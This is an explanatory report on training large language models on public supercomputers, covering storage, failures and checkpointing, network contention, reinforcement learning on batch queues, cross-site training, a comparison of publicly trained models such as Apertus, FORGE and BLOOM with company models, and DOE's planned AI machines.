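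Slow storage was the main remaining cause of uneven speed. Everyone on Alps shared the same disk-based file system, so other users' work could slow down the training run. The Apertus data took up 63 terabytes in about 2,800 files, which thousands of processes read at once. CSCS moved these files to faster solid-state storage and kept saved states, which are written in large, sequential blocks, on ordinary disks. It moved temporary compiler files into each node's own memory, because thousands of processes writing to the same shared files had caused crashes. The storage problem partly came back with the 8-billion-parameter model, which used fewer nodes but read text faster.

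The project also interfered with other users' work. Converting the text to tokens took only about 60 node-hours but slowed the file system for other users. Researchers also collected files from so many websites that internet providers mistook the traffic for an attack. If the providers had blocked Alps, every project on the machine would have lost access to outside services.

Commercial AI clusters have similar faults. Lablup reports that a 60-node job on the 63-node cluster that trained Solar Open took more than eight hours to start, because many nodes reading small pieces of files overloaded the storage system. Tests on two to four nodes had shown no problem. Engineers from five organisations compared their monitoring data, reorganised the files and cut the time to under eight minutes. The engineers at CSCS, however, had to solve such problems while serving climate scientists and other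 users on the same machine.

### Failures and checkpoints

Hardware also breaks during a long run, so the training program regularly saves its state in a *checkpoint*. Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely loses a lot of work after each failure.

Engineers usually balance the two with the Young–Daly formula. Suppose saving takes a time *d*, the average time between failures is *M* and the program saves every *T*. Saving takes up a share *d*/*T* of the run. A failure falls on average halfway between two checkpoints and wastes *T*/2 of work, which costs a share *T*/(2*M*). The total is smallest when the two shares are equal:

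*T* = √(2 × *d* × *M*)

If saving takes 60 seconds and a failure happens every 8 hours (28,800 seconds), *T* is √(2 × 60 × 28,800), or about 1,860 seconds, so the program should save every 31 minutes. It then loses about 6.5 percent of its time, half to saving and half to repeating work lost in failures, plus the time needed to restart.

The Apertus team saved a checkpoint every 250 steps, an interval it chose with this formula. With a batch of 16.8 million tokens, that would be about 24 minutes on 4,096 GPUs. Saving in the background caused only a small dip in training speed.

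Lablup measured all the quantities in the formula on its commercial cluster. In 1,294 hours of training, 23 runs ended abnormally, an average of one every 56 hours. Saving took 18 seconds in the main phase, so the ideal interval was 45 minutes. The team saved every 134 minutes and lost about 2.2 percent of its time, against about 1.3 percent at the ideal interval. Restarting took longer than the formula assumes, because loading the checkpoint and data took a median of 31 minutes. Operators also kept some nodes out of large jobs because of faults or slow performance, and three of the 63 nodes accounted for more than half of these exclusions.

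The average time between failures shrinks as a job grows, because one GPU's failure can stop the whole job. Lablup reports that Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs, or one every three hours and one per roughly 50,000 GPU-hours. Lablup also cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 30 minutes, which is the same rate per GPU-hour. The next table applies this rate to jobs of different sizes, assuming 60 seconds to save a checkpoint and 30 minutes to restart.

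| GPUs in the job | Time between failures | Best checkpoint interval | Time lost to saving and repeated work | Time lost to restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 hours | 110 minutes | 2% | 0.5% |
| 4,096 | 12 hours | 38 minutes | 5% | 4% |
| 16,384 | 3 hours | 19 minutes | 10% | 16% |
| 39,424 (Frontier's modules) | 76 minutes | 12 minutes | 16% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 8 minutes | 26% | 100% |

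The formula becomes inaccurate in the last rows, where failures come almost as often as checkpoints, but the trend is clear. Restarts of the same length would take up little of a run on a few thousand GPUs but more than a third of a run on all of Frontier. At 100,000 GPUs, the job would do nothing but restart. Companies train on clusters of that size, so they must restart much faster, have fewer failures or keep training without the broken parts.

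Frontier's failure rate may differ from Meta's because Frontier uses different chips and cooling. But *Aurora* reports that failures on Aurora, Frontier's sister machine, are in line with those of recent large AI training systems, which suggests that Frontier's rate is not far from Meta's. A chip on Aurora can also return a wrong result without reporting an error, and in training, one wrong gradient could spread to every copy of the model. Argonne looks for such chips with programs whose results must match bit for bit, and runs a random selection of its tests before each job.

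*Application Failures and Machine Computational Efficiency* (2026) uses Frontier's usage data to model the computing time lost to failures and checkpoints, accounting for job size, failure rate and storage speed. Jobs on Frontier cluster strongly around certain sizes and durations, and each job can fit only a whole number of checkpoints. The checkpoint interval given by the Young–Daly formula rarely divides a 12-hour job evenly, so a training program has to save again at the end of the job, however recently it last did so.

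Spare nodes make restarts faster. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) studied two and a half years of GPU errors on Delta, an academic AI system, and projected that larger machines would need 5 to 20 percent extra capacity to cover GPU failures. On Frontier, that would be roughly 500 to 2,000 nodes. Lablup's cluster had three spare nodes for its 60-node jobs, but operators often used them for other work. After one hardware replacement, missing software licences kept nodes out of service, and automatic restarts failed for hours because fewer than 60 nodes were available.

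A shared machine has many other nodes, but they are running other people's jobs. A team can request spare nodes so that the program can restart within the same job after a failure, but Oak Ridge charges for every node a job requests, even those it doesn't use. Without spares, the training run goes back to the queue after a failure, and the wait may matter more than anything in the Young–Daly formula.

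### Neighbours on the network

A training job also shares the network with other users' jobs, and it spends much of its time communicating over that network. Raffi and colleagues ran tests on European supercomputers with a program that sends the same messages as real training but replaces the arithmetic with timed pauses. Once a job spread beyond one node, most methods spent between 30 and 80 percent of their time waiting for communication. They then ran several of these jobs side by side.

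When a job ran alone, the placement of its nodes hardly mattered. When other jobs were running, the effect of placement depended on the machine and the method. On LUMI, jobs that combined pipeline parallelism with other methods showed no significant slowdown, probably because each node holds eight GPUs, which keeps much of the traffic inside the node. On Alps, most of these jobs also ran at nearly full speed. On Leonardo, in Italy, a mixture-of-experts model on about 1,000 GPUs took up to 65 percent longer on average when Slurm scattered it across more than ten network groups. On Germany's JUPITER, a dense model spread over several groups ran about 15 percent slower, but only 5 percent slower when its nodes were allocated in blocks of four, with one block per network switch.

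These tests probably overstate the problem. On one LUMI node, a real training program took about 2.5 times as long as the test program, so real jobs spend a smaller share of their time on the network. Apertus is consistent with this, since its engineers traced most of the remaining interference from other users to storage, not the network. A job that filled a whole machine would have few neighbours, so its main problem would be its own traffic.

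### Why reinforcement learning fits a batch queue badly

Pretraining suits a queue in one respect, because every node does the same kind of work throughout a job. In reinforcement learning, some GPUs generate answers while others update the parameters and send the new ones back. The share of GPUs each task needs changes as the model learns, for example if its answers get longer. A batch job has a fixed set of nodes, so one group often waits for the other, and the idle nodes still count against the project's allocation. Graders may also need services that run continuously, such as a sandbox for testing the model's code, but a queue ends every job after a set time.

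CSCS ran reinforcement learning for Apertus on thousands of GPUs, and Coles and colleagues found the software much less mature than the software for pretraining. It combined a training program called VeRL with SGLang, which runs copies of the model. In VeRL, several copies on one node each picked a network port at random, and two of them sometimes picked the same one. At small scale, the chance of this was about 0.6 percent. If that is the chance for one node, the chance of at least one collision among 256 nodes is

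1 − (1 − 0.006)^256 ≈ 0.78

which matches the 78 percent that the team found at that scale. Long runs were impractical until it fixed the fault.

Loading the model also demanded far more data than the shared file system could deliver. Apertus takes up about 150 gigabytes, and VeRL had each of thousands of GPUs read it from disk separately. The engineers changed the program so that one process read the model and passed it to the others over the fast network. Building a working software package could take 8 to 10 hours, so each attempted repair took most of a day. The team eventually ran jobs of 18 to 24 hours without interruption. Frontier's standard rules would have stopped any such job on more than 64 nodes after 12 hours.

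Supercomputing centres are starting to adapt. CSCS is moving a smaller part of Alps from Slurm to Kubernetes, which companies use to keep services running continuously. This will help with writing and grading answers, but not with adjusting the parameters of a large model.

### Training across several supercomputers

If one allocation is too small, a team could try to combine several. Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (*Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, 2026) trained one model on Frontier, LUMI and Snellius, the Dutch national supercomputer, which are up to 7,400 kilometres apart. Their claim that a single award on a public machine is not enough to train a language model is too strong, since Apertus needed only Alps, although on special terms.

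The researchers used DiLoCo because ordinary data parallelism averages gradients after every step, which is far too often for a connection across the Atlantic. In DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then sends a central server the total change in its parameters. The server averages the changes, giving more weight to sites that processed more text, and sends back a new shared model. A site can join or leave between rounds, so the run continues when a job at one site reaches its time limit.

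The server also assigns each site a block of the training text and reclaims it if the site stops responding. In a run of almost 24 hours, sites dropped out four times. The server reclaimed 1.2 percent of the blocks it had assigned, and no block was lost or used twice. Frontier processed 58 percent of the text, LUMI 32 percent and Snellius 10 percent, in proportion to how fast each site worked and how long it took part.

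Each exchange of parameters took about 90 to 100 seconds, no matter how long the sites trained in between. Overhead fell from 32 percent of the time with 100 steps between exchanges to 5.7 percent with 1,000, but longer gaps let the copies drift apart, which can make the model worse.

The three-site model was already worse than one trained in a single place, as measured by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. After the same number of steps, it scored 34.7, compared with 28.2 for a model trained only on Snellius. A two-site run on LUMI and Snellius scored 37.5 and took 19 hours 48 minutes, compared with 5 hours 41 minutes on Snellius alone. Palanciyan and colleagues describe the benefit as operational rather than competitive. The method helps a team that has scattered allocations and no other way to use them. The researchers also wrote a planner that estimates the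 queue at each site and sends jobs where they should start soonest. In an idealised projection, training with the planner finished 18 to 43 percent sooner than waiting for all the sites to be free.

The experiment was very small. The model had 0.6 billion parameters, and the Frontier part used eight half-modules, or one of the machine's 9,856 nodes. Each exchange sent 1.3 gigabytes of parameters. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter would send 2,000 gigabytes, and at the same speed one exchange would take about a day and a half.

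## Which language models have been trained on public supercomputers, and how good are they?

Public supercomputers have produced many finished language models, but none was a frontier model. The largest is Apertus, a Swiss model with 70 billion parameters, which took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. xAI used about 80 times as much computing on Grok 4 in the same year. DOE's finished models are much smaller, and DOE's Frontier supercomputer could repeat all their main training runs in a little over a day. Apertus scores well below company models of the same size that had about the same amount of pretraining, so a shortage of computing can't explain that gap.

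### Finished models from US government machines

Several DOE laboratories began training their own models because general-purpose ones handled scientific language badly. Models trained on ordinary web text often do worse on the vocabulary of fields such as molecular chemistry, according to *Mega AI* (2025), a Pacific Northwest National Laboratory project that used scientific literature instead. Oak Ridge had done the same on Frontier two years earlier, releasing 13 models trained on scientific articles (Yin, Dash and colleagues, *FORGE*, 2023). Most have 1.44 billion parameters, and some of those cover a single field such as biology or physics. The largest released model, FORGE-L, has 22.4 billion parameters and was trained on 257 billion tokens, though the paper's abstract mentions models of up to 26 billion parameters.

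Oak Ridge later turned the training run into a benchmark for Frontier's successor. The benchmark document, OLCF's *FORGE*, gives a reference speed of 261,000 tokens per second on 128 nodes, so a full run takes

257 × 10^9 tokens ÷ 261,000 tokens per second ≈ 985,000 seconds, or 11.4 days

That is about 35,000 node-hours, or 280,000 half-module hours. INCITE awards are usually at least 14 times larger. The rule of six gives an average speed of about 34 teraflop/s per half-module, or 18 percent of its peak.

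Yin and colleagues report that the FORGE models matched or beat comparable models of the time and worked well on scientific tasks such as sorting papers by subject, but these tests are narrow. FORGE-L was trained on only about 11 tokens of text per parameter, while developers now use at least 20. More than 200 million articles yielded only 257 billion tokens, so a larger model of this kind would have needed text from outside science. In a related project, Yin, Bose and colleagues trained and released a set of models for materials science, described in *Comparative Study of Large Language Model Architectures on Frontier*.

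Argonne had much larger plans for its AuroraGPT project, which aimed to build models with 8 billion to 400 billion parameters or more, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *AuroraGPT*. The laboratory funded the project from its own research budget. In a December talk, *AuroraGPT*, Foreman (2025) presented two models trained on Aurora. One had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens using 64 nodes. The other had 2 billion parameters and was trained on 7 trillion tokens, using 256 nodes in one run and 520 in another. Three months earlier, Thakur's *AuroraGPT* (2025) had described a plan to move from 7 billion parameters to 70 billion.

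Foreman blames the slow progress on new hardware, training frameworks that did not support it, and a file system that other users could disrupt. Engineers also had to wait when they tested changes, because the program that assigned text to training batches ran on a single device and took about an hour to prepare 2 trillion tokens. A parallel version took two minutes. Foreman and Thakur present loss curves and evaluation plans but no benchmark scores for the pretrained models, so outsiders can't easily judge them. Argonne offers its researchers several fine-tuned AuroraGPT models, alongside much stronger open-weight models from companies.

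Vooturi and colleagues at Intel trained two models on Aurora on 4 trillion tokens each, using 3,072 GPU tiles. Mula-1B is a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters. Mula-7B-A1B is a mixture of experts with 6.9 billion parameters, of which 1.3 billion are active for each token, so training each model took about the same amount of computation. On MMLU, a test of four-option multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, the dense model scored 25.9 percent, about what guessing would give, and the mixture of experts scored 47.3 percent.

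OLMoE is the better comparison because it has the same design and the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, trained it on the same text. OLMoE averaged 68.5 percent on nine tests and Mula-7B-A1B averaged 67.0. OLMoE's training went through the text 1.3 times and Mula's only once, which could explain the small difference. Aurora can therefore train a small model about as well as an Nvidia cluster can, although the scores don't measure training speed.

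Of the DOE training runs, the one that used the most compute was probably for a 3.5-billion-parameter model that Geiping and colleagues trained on Frontier in late 2024. The model reuses some of its layers many times for each token, so the rule of six underestimates its training compute. The team ran up to 21 jobs of up to 12 hours each on 4,096 half-modules, which comes to roughly 2 × 10^23 FLOP at the speeds they measured. They built the model to test an idea about reasoning, and it has a small fraction of the parameters of a typical company model.

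The Department of Defense has a much smaller example at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. In *Scaling Performance of Large Language Model Pretraining*, Interrante-Grant, Varela-Rosa and colleagues (2025) trained a model on binary code, the machine instructions that a compiler produces. They compiled the code from 202 million functions in open-source programs. The largest version has 350 million parameters, and they trained it on 256 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Unlike a chatbot, it fills in hidden tokens instead of writing new text.

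The functions took up nearly 2 terabytes. The team converted them to tokens and discarded everything else, which left 25 gigabytes, small enough to copy to every node and avoid the shared disks. At two bytes per token, 25 gigabytes would be about 12 billion tokens, and ten training passes through them would take less than a hundredth of the arithmetic used to train FORGE-L. The team reports that speed grew almost in proportion to the number of nodes, but gives no accuracy results or GPU-hours.

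The record for Livermore and Los Alamos is harder to establish because much of their computing is classified and NNSA would have no obligation to announce a language model trained on El Capitan.

### Demonstration runs

The largest models on DOE machines come from demonstration runs. The best known is a ten-step test of a trillion-parameter model on Frontier. Vooturi and colleagues trained for longer on Aurora, using mixture-of-experts models with 20, 100 and 220 billion parameters, but they stopped each one after 100 billion tokens, a fortieth of what the two small Mula models received. The largest has 10 billion active parameters, so its training took about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a fifth of the FLOP for FORGE-L. The loss fell faster for the larger models, as expected, which is evidence that the software computed correctly.

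The U.S. Department of Energy also plans a general model for scientists, Genesis-Science-1, but was still collecting training data for it in August and September 2026.

### BLOOM and the models that followed it abroad

The first well-known language model trained on a public supercomputer was BLOOM. BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers coordinated by the company Hugging Face, trained it in 2022 on France's Jean Zay supercomputer near Paris. BLOOM had 176 billion parameters, slightly more than OpenAI's GPT-3, and was trained on 366 billion tokens in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Training took nearly four months on 384 Nvidia A100 GPUs, or about 1.1 million GPU-hours.

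BLOOM was a big achievement for public research, but it was trained on too little data for its size, only about two tokens per parameter. Less than three weeks after the run began, Google's DeepMind reported that about 20 was much better. At that ratio, the same amount of computation could have trained a model with about 57 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens. That model would probably have been stronger than BLOOM and far cheaper to run. In English, BLOOM performed about as well as the original GPT-3, which was two years old by then.

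Japan's Fugaku-LLM, released in 2024, is unusual because it was trained on Fugaku, a supercomputer without GPUs. Researchers from several Japanese universities and companies trained the 13-billion-parameter model on 13,824 of Fugaku's nodes, using about 380 billion tokens, most of them Japanese. The training run took only about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. The model averaged 5.5 out of 10 on a Japanese version of MT-Bench, a test in which a stronger model grades the answers. That was a good score for a model trained from scratch in Japan.

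Most of the later models come from Europe, where the EU's supercomputing programme, EuroHPC, grants time on machines in several countries:

- On LUMI in Finland, the company Silo AI and the University of Turku trained Poro, a 34-billion-parameter model for Finnish and English. The Latvian company Tilde later used LUMI for a 30-billion-parameter model. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), it covers 34 European languages, and its training alternated between equal shares for every language and the natural distribution, which favours the big ones.
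- On MareNostrum 5 in Spain, the Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained Salamandra. A separate team with members in several countries trained *EuroLLM-22B* on about 4 trillion tokens with 400 Nvidia H100 GPUs. It has 22.6 billion parameters.
- On Leonardo in Italy, the consortium OpenEuroLLM trained Prelude 9B with 1,024 GPUs.

OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B*, announced on December 2, 2026, is the newest of these. It is the consortium's first official model, which it calls experimental. It has 9.1 billion parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, 80 percent of them in English and the rest in 35 other languages. OpenEuroLLM has not yet released a version that follows instructions. It has released the code, the training logs and copies of the model saved at different stages of training, so researchers can study how the model changed. The data from the final phase were still to come,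 according to GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026).

Developers have only just begun to use JUPITER, Europe's fastest supercomputer, to train language models. The EuroLLM team plans to use it for versions that handle images, speech and video, according to CentraleSupélec's *Release of EuroLLM-22B, a large, fully open-source language model, trained in Europe*. In November 2026 the French cloud company OVHcloud presented its first language model, Olala mini 7A1B. The project received computing time worth €7 million on three public supercomputers, JUPITER, MeluXina in Luxembourg and Jean Zay, according to Telecompaper's *OVHcloud moves up AI value chain with launch of first in-house LLM*.

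Weather models, such as *AERIS* (2025), and materials models learn from gridded weather records or atomic structures instead of text, so training them is a different workload. A good forecast doesn't show how well a machine can train a general-purpose language model.

### The completed runs side by side

The next table lists the main completed runs from largest to smallest. The FLOP column uses the rule of six, counting only active parameters for the mixture-of-experts model. The estimate for the model by Geiping and colleagues instead comes from measured speed.

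| Model | Machine | Year | Parameters | Tokens | Processors | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B | Alps | 2025 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | up to 4,096 GH200 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Apertus-8B | Alps | 2025 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | GH200 | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| Salamandra-7B | MareNostrum 5 | 2024 | 7.8 billion | 12.9 trillion | H100 | 6.0 × 10^23 |
| Prelude 9B | Leonardo | 2026 | 9.1 billion | 10 trillion | 1,024 A100 | 5.5 × 10^23 |
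| EuroLLM-22B | MareNostrum 5 | 2025 | 22.6 billion | 4 trillion | 400 H100 | 5.4 × 10^23 |
| BLOOM | Jean Zay | 2022 | 176 billion | 366 billion | 384 A100 | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| TildeOpen | LUMI | 2025 | 30 billion | about 2 trillion | MI250X | 3.6 × 10^23 |
| Poro | LUMI | 2024 | 34 billion | 1 trillion | MI250X | 2.0 × 10^23 |
| Geiping and colleagues | Frontier | 2024 | 3.5 billion | 0.8 trillion | 4,096 half-modules | about 2 × 10^23 |
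| AuroraGPT-7B | Aurora | 2025 | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 768 tiles | 8.4 × 10^22 |
| AuroraGPT-2B | Aurora | 2025 | 2 billion | 7 trillion | 3,072 or 6,240 tiles | 8.4 × 10^22 |
| FORGE-L | Frontier | 2023 | 22.4 billion | 257 billion | 1,024 half-modules | 3.5 × 10^22 |
| Mula-1B and Mula-7B-A1B | Aurora | 2026 | 1.3 and 6.9 billion | 4 trillion each | 3,072 tiles | 3.1 × 10^22 each |
| Fugaku-LLM | Fugaku | 2024 | 13 billion | 380 billion | 13,824 CPU nodes | 3.0 × 10^22 |

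Apertus-70B, trained on Alps, used about nine times as much compute as any other model in the table. Grok 4, a frontier model of 2025, used about 79 times as much as Apertus-70B. BLOOM was closer to the frontier in 2022, although it was trained on a French national supercomputer far less powerful than Alps. The largest company run that year was Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters, was trained on 780 billion tokens and used 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, six and a half times BLOOM's total.

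The DOE runs are further behind. Training Grok 4 took about 6,000 times as much computation as training either AuroraGPT model. All the DOE runs in the table total about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which the whole of Frontier could do in about 27 hours at 32 percent of its peak speed. DOE's training runs have therefore been far smaller than its hardware allows. At the same speed, Frontier could repeat even the Apertus-70B run in about 15 days.

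European plans are larger. In December 2025 EuroHPC gave OpenEuroLLM more than 10 million GPU-hours on LUMI, Leonardo, JUPITER and MareNostrum 5, according to OpenEuroLLM (2025). If every GPU trained as fast as those in the Apertus run, that would provide about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The real figure will be lower because most of these machines have slower chips and the project also has to run experiments. OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026) mentions a larger model after the first, but the project's coordinator, Jan Hajič of Charles University, said the project still needed more computing to create the final models.

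### Scores against company models

The Apertus team tested its own models and many others with the same software, so the scores are more comparable than those that each developer publishes separately. The results below, in percent, are from *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025). The first column is for the model straight after pretraining, and the others are for the version that follows instructions. Global-MMLU is MMLU translated into many languages. The coding and mathematics column averages six tests, and the culture column averages five tests of regional and cultural knowledge.

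| Model | Developer | MMLU, pretrained | MMLU, instruct | Global-MMLU | Coding and mathematics | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B | Swiss universities and CSCS | 65.2 | 69.6 | 62.7 | 54.4 | 61.5 |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.3 70B | Meta | 75.9 | 87.5 | 77.8 | 74.3 | 69.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba | 83.3 | 86.6 | 77.7 | 74.6 | 66.8 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Allen Institute for AI | 71.9 | 77.9 | 61.3 | 56.7 | 58.1 |
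| Gemma 3 27B | Google | not tested | 83.6 | 75.3 | 73.1 | 67.7 |
| EuroLLM-22B (preview) | European consortium | not tested | 65.3 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 57.0 |
| Apertus-8B | Swiss universities and CSCS | 61.6 | 60.9 | 55.7 | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | 63.4 | 72.4 | 57.1 | 60.0 | 58.2 |
| Salamandra-7B | Barcelona Supercomputing Center | not tested | 52.4 | 43.1 | 19.4 | 52.8 |

(The Llama row combines the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 with the instruction-following version of Llama 3.3, which came out later in 2024.)

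Apertus-70B performs clearly worse than the company models. Llama and Qwen2.5 came out about a year before it and still lead by 17 or 18 points on MMLU and by about 20 points in coding and mathematics. Gemma 3 came out six months before Apertus and has well under half as many parameters, but it also scores higher in every column. Apertus-70B scored 30.6 percent on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions on which guessing would score 25 percent.

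Apertus does better on tests of languages and culture, which its developers cared about most. The pretrained 70-billion-parameter version had the best score of any model tested on XCOPA, a test of everyday cause and effect in many languages. Apertus-8B roughly ties Llama 3.1 8B on culture but is well behind in mathematics. None of the public models in the table comes close to the best company model of its size on every test.

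The comparison has some weaknesses. MMLU questions have been on the internet for years, and some models have probably been trained on them. The Apertus team also chose the tests, but that would more likely help its own model than hurt it.

### How much of the gap is computing?

Apertus-70B and Llama 3.1 70B both have about 70 billion parameters and were pretrained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the size of the final run does not explain the 10.7-point difference between their pretrained versions on MMLU. Qwen2.5-72B was pretrained on about 18 trillion tokens, a fifth more.

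Post-training widens the gap. Llama gains 11.6 points between its pretrained and instruction-following versions, while Apertus gains 4.4. About 60 percent of the final 17.9-point gap was there before post-training. This estimate is rough because the two columns come from slightly different ways of asking the questions. Apertus-8B even loses a little between them. Post-training probably matters more for coding and mathematics. Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out that most of the other models had gone through reinforcement learning, which improves these skills, and that Apertus had not.

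Data explain some of the difference in pretraining. The Apertus team used only openly available text and left out websites that had asked AI companies not to collect their pages, even if the text was collected before the request. About 40 percent of the training text was in languages other than English, and the data covered more than 1,800 languages. The team also used the Goldfish objective, which leaves some tokens out of the training signal so that the model can't learn to recite long passages. The team reports that this prevented recitation without hurting the model's other abilities.

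Comparing Apertus-70B with the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 32B helps separate the effect of language mix from the effect of using open data. OLMo 2's training text is also public, but it focuses on English. OLMo 2 32B was trained on about 6 trillion tokens with roughly a fifth of the computation used for Apertus-70B, yet its pretrained version scored 6.7 points higher on MMLU. Apertus-70B led by 57.0 to 50.6 on INCLUDE, a test of regional knowledge in 44 languages. So a model can do well in English on open data with less computation than Apertus used, and part of Apertus's deficit in English comes from covering so many other languages.

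The language mix can't be the whole explanation, though. Apertus-8B was trained on much the same text as its larger sibling, but its pretrained version was only 1.8 points behind Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, and the gap grew to 10.7 points at 70 billion parameters. Meta's larger model beat its smaller one by 12.5 points, while the larger Apertus beat the smaller by only 3.6, so the Swiss team gained much less from the extra computation. Hernández-Cano and colleagues note that the difference between their two models is smaller than usual, but they do not settle on a cause in their comparison of scores.

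One possible cause is how the team chose its recipe. It tested its design mostly on models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, plus short runs with a 7-billion-parameter design, and choices that work at those sizes don't always work for a model ten times as large. Companies can do trial runs at a larger scale, so computing may still matter through the experiments that come before the main run. A public project usually gets only enough computer time for one attempt, so it can't start again if the recipe turns out to be flawed.

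EuroLLM-22B is another reason to doubt that more FLOP would have been enough. It was trained with about a twelfth of the FLOP of Apertus-70B but scored within 1.4 points of it in coding and mathematics, and within 4.3 points on MMLU. The gap between EuroLLM-22B and Gemma 3 27B is easier to attribute at least partly to compute. Google trained Gemma 3 27B on about 14 trillion tokens, using roughly four times the FLOP of EuroLLM-22B, and it scored 18 points higher on MMLU.

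The effect of staff is the hardest to measure because staff influence the data, the recipe and the post-training. Apertus had a core team of 17 people, many of them at universities, and a larger group of contributors. Meta's paper on the Llama 3 models names several hundred people. Company teams had also trained earlier generations of their models, while the Swiss group was training at this scale for the first time. More Apertus-sized allocations on other public machines would not supply that experience. A public team would need both experience and more computing to train at the frontier, where the computing shortfall is about 80-fold.

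## Will the new AI machines at the national laboratories be large enough?

Lux, the first of DOE's new AI machines, is too small to train a frontier model in a useful time. Equinox, which should come next, would be only about twice as fast. Solstice, a planned machine with 100,000 GPUs, could repeat the largest publicly known training run in under three months. But Solstice has no announced delivery date, and DOE has not said what share of it government scientists will get.

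All three belong to the Genesis Mission, a DOE-led program that President Trump began by executive order in November 2025. It aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science and engineering within ten years. Darío Gil, DOE's Under Secretary for Science, directs it. According to ALCF, the mission has two main technical projects besides the new computers. The American Science Cloud will connect DOE's supercomputers, instruments and data so that researchers can use them through one system. The Transformational AI Models Consortium develops shared tools for building, testing and running scientific models.

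### Lux

Lux, which is at Oak Ridge like Frontier, came later than planned. Electronics360's *Lux and Discovery signal DOE's shift to AI-native supercomputing* (2025) put its arrival in early 2026, and AMD later gave October as the likely start for funded projects. Lux entered the TOP500 on November 16 in 14th place, with 220.79 petaflop/s on Linpack. Amir's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026) reported on November 20 that it was live.

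According to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, Lux has more than 4,000 of AMD's MI355X GPUs in over 500 nodes. Each GPU reaches 5 petaflop/s in FP8, which gives about 20 exaflop/s for the machine. The chip runs at half that speed in FP16, so Lux's FP16 peak is about 10 exaflop/s, two thirds of Frontier's, with about a tenth as many GPU modules.

Lux has some features that older DOE machines lack. Each GPU has 288 GB of memory, so a node has 2.3 TB and can run a trillion-parameter model by itself. Lux supports Kubernetes alongside Slurm, so some nodes can run permanent services while others take jobs from a queue. That suits reinforcement learning, which works poorly in an ordinary queue. But these services take nodes away from large jobs, and Oak Ridge warns that a full-system job may get fewer than 4,000 GPUs.

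Lux's network is ordinary for an AI cluster. Each GPU has one 400-gigabit Ethernet link, which carries 50 GB/s. Relative to its FP16 speed, Lux has less than a third as much bandwidth between nodes as Frontier, and about as much as the commercial B200 cluster that Lablup describes. Dense models should run well on it, but mixture-of-experts models may run less well because only eight GPUs share a node's fast links.

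### Equinox and Solstice

The state of Argonne's two machines is less clear. In *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025), the Department of Energy promised to start construction for Equinox, planned with 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, immediately and expected delivery in 2026. ITPro's *US Department of Energy's supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox* narrowed the delivery estimate to the first half of 2026.

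Accounts of how far the work has got have since differed. NVIDIA's *Powering the Next American Century* reports a public conversation in the first half of 2026 between Energy Secretary Chris Wright and Ian Buck, an Nvidia vice president, and describes Equinox as "being stood up now". An Argonne National Laboratory page lists both machines as "in the planning stages", and a page from its computing facility describes them as "still in early stages of development". Neither Argonne page has a date, so both could be older than the conversation. The best evidence comes from Lux, at Oak Ridge. If Lux was the first Genesis Mission supercomputer to go live, as Amir reported, Equinox was not yet in service in late November.

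DOE originally planned to build Solstice with 100,000 Blackwell GPUs. At the 2026 event, Buck described 100,000 GPUs of the next generation, Vera Rubin, with a total speed of 5,000 exaflop/s. Buck said this was five times the combined speed of the TOP500 list. The comparison can't be based on the list's Linpack scores, since the top five machines add up to only 7.4 exaflop/s.

Nvidia's totals are a poor guide to training speed because they are for calculations with four-bit numbers, which are used mostly for running finished models. The 5,000 exaflop/s works out to 50 petaflop/s per GPU, and the 2,200 exaflop/s that Nvidia gave for Equinox and the original Solstice together works out to 20. In FP16, a Vera Rubin GPU reaches about 4 petaflop/s and a Blackwell GPU about 2.25, so the advertised totals are 9 to 12 times the FP16 peaks.

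DOE gave no delivery date for Solstice when it announced the machine. A chart DOE presented in March 2026 lists it among future systems, but Argonne's web pages still describe it as planned. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't* describes it as the project's second phase, after Equinox, with a 200-megawatt power supply. Argonne expects to house Equinox in an existing building and Solstice elsewhere on its campus. Lockwood, who disputed the reports about Oak Ridge's trillion-parameter test, wrote in notes on Solstice that it was unclear who was paying for the machine, where it would go and what science it was for. Argonne also announced three smaller Nvidia systems, Tara, Minerva and Janus.

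### Discovery, Doudna and the Los Alamos machines

Discovery will succeed Frontier. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers* gives 2028 as the delivery date for Discovery, and Electronics360 expects the first users in 2029. It will have AMD's MI430X GPUs, each with 432 GB of memory, more than three times as much as a Frontier module. AMD designed the chip to be fast in both FP64 and low-precision formats, so Discovery will still be a simulation machine that can also train models. The announcements don't give the number of GPUs, which is needed to estimate how long a training run would take.

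When a machine becomes available may matter more than its size. The world's AI computing capacity has recently grown 2.5 to 3.3 times a year. If that continues, capacity in late 2029 will be 16 to 36 times what it is now, and a machine that looks large in 2026 could be ordinary by the time scientists can use it. Each year of delay would likewise make Solstice smaller relative to the world's capacity.

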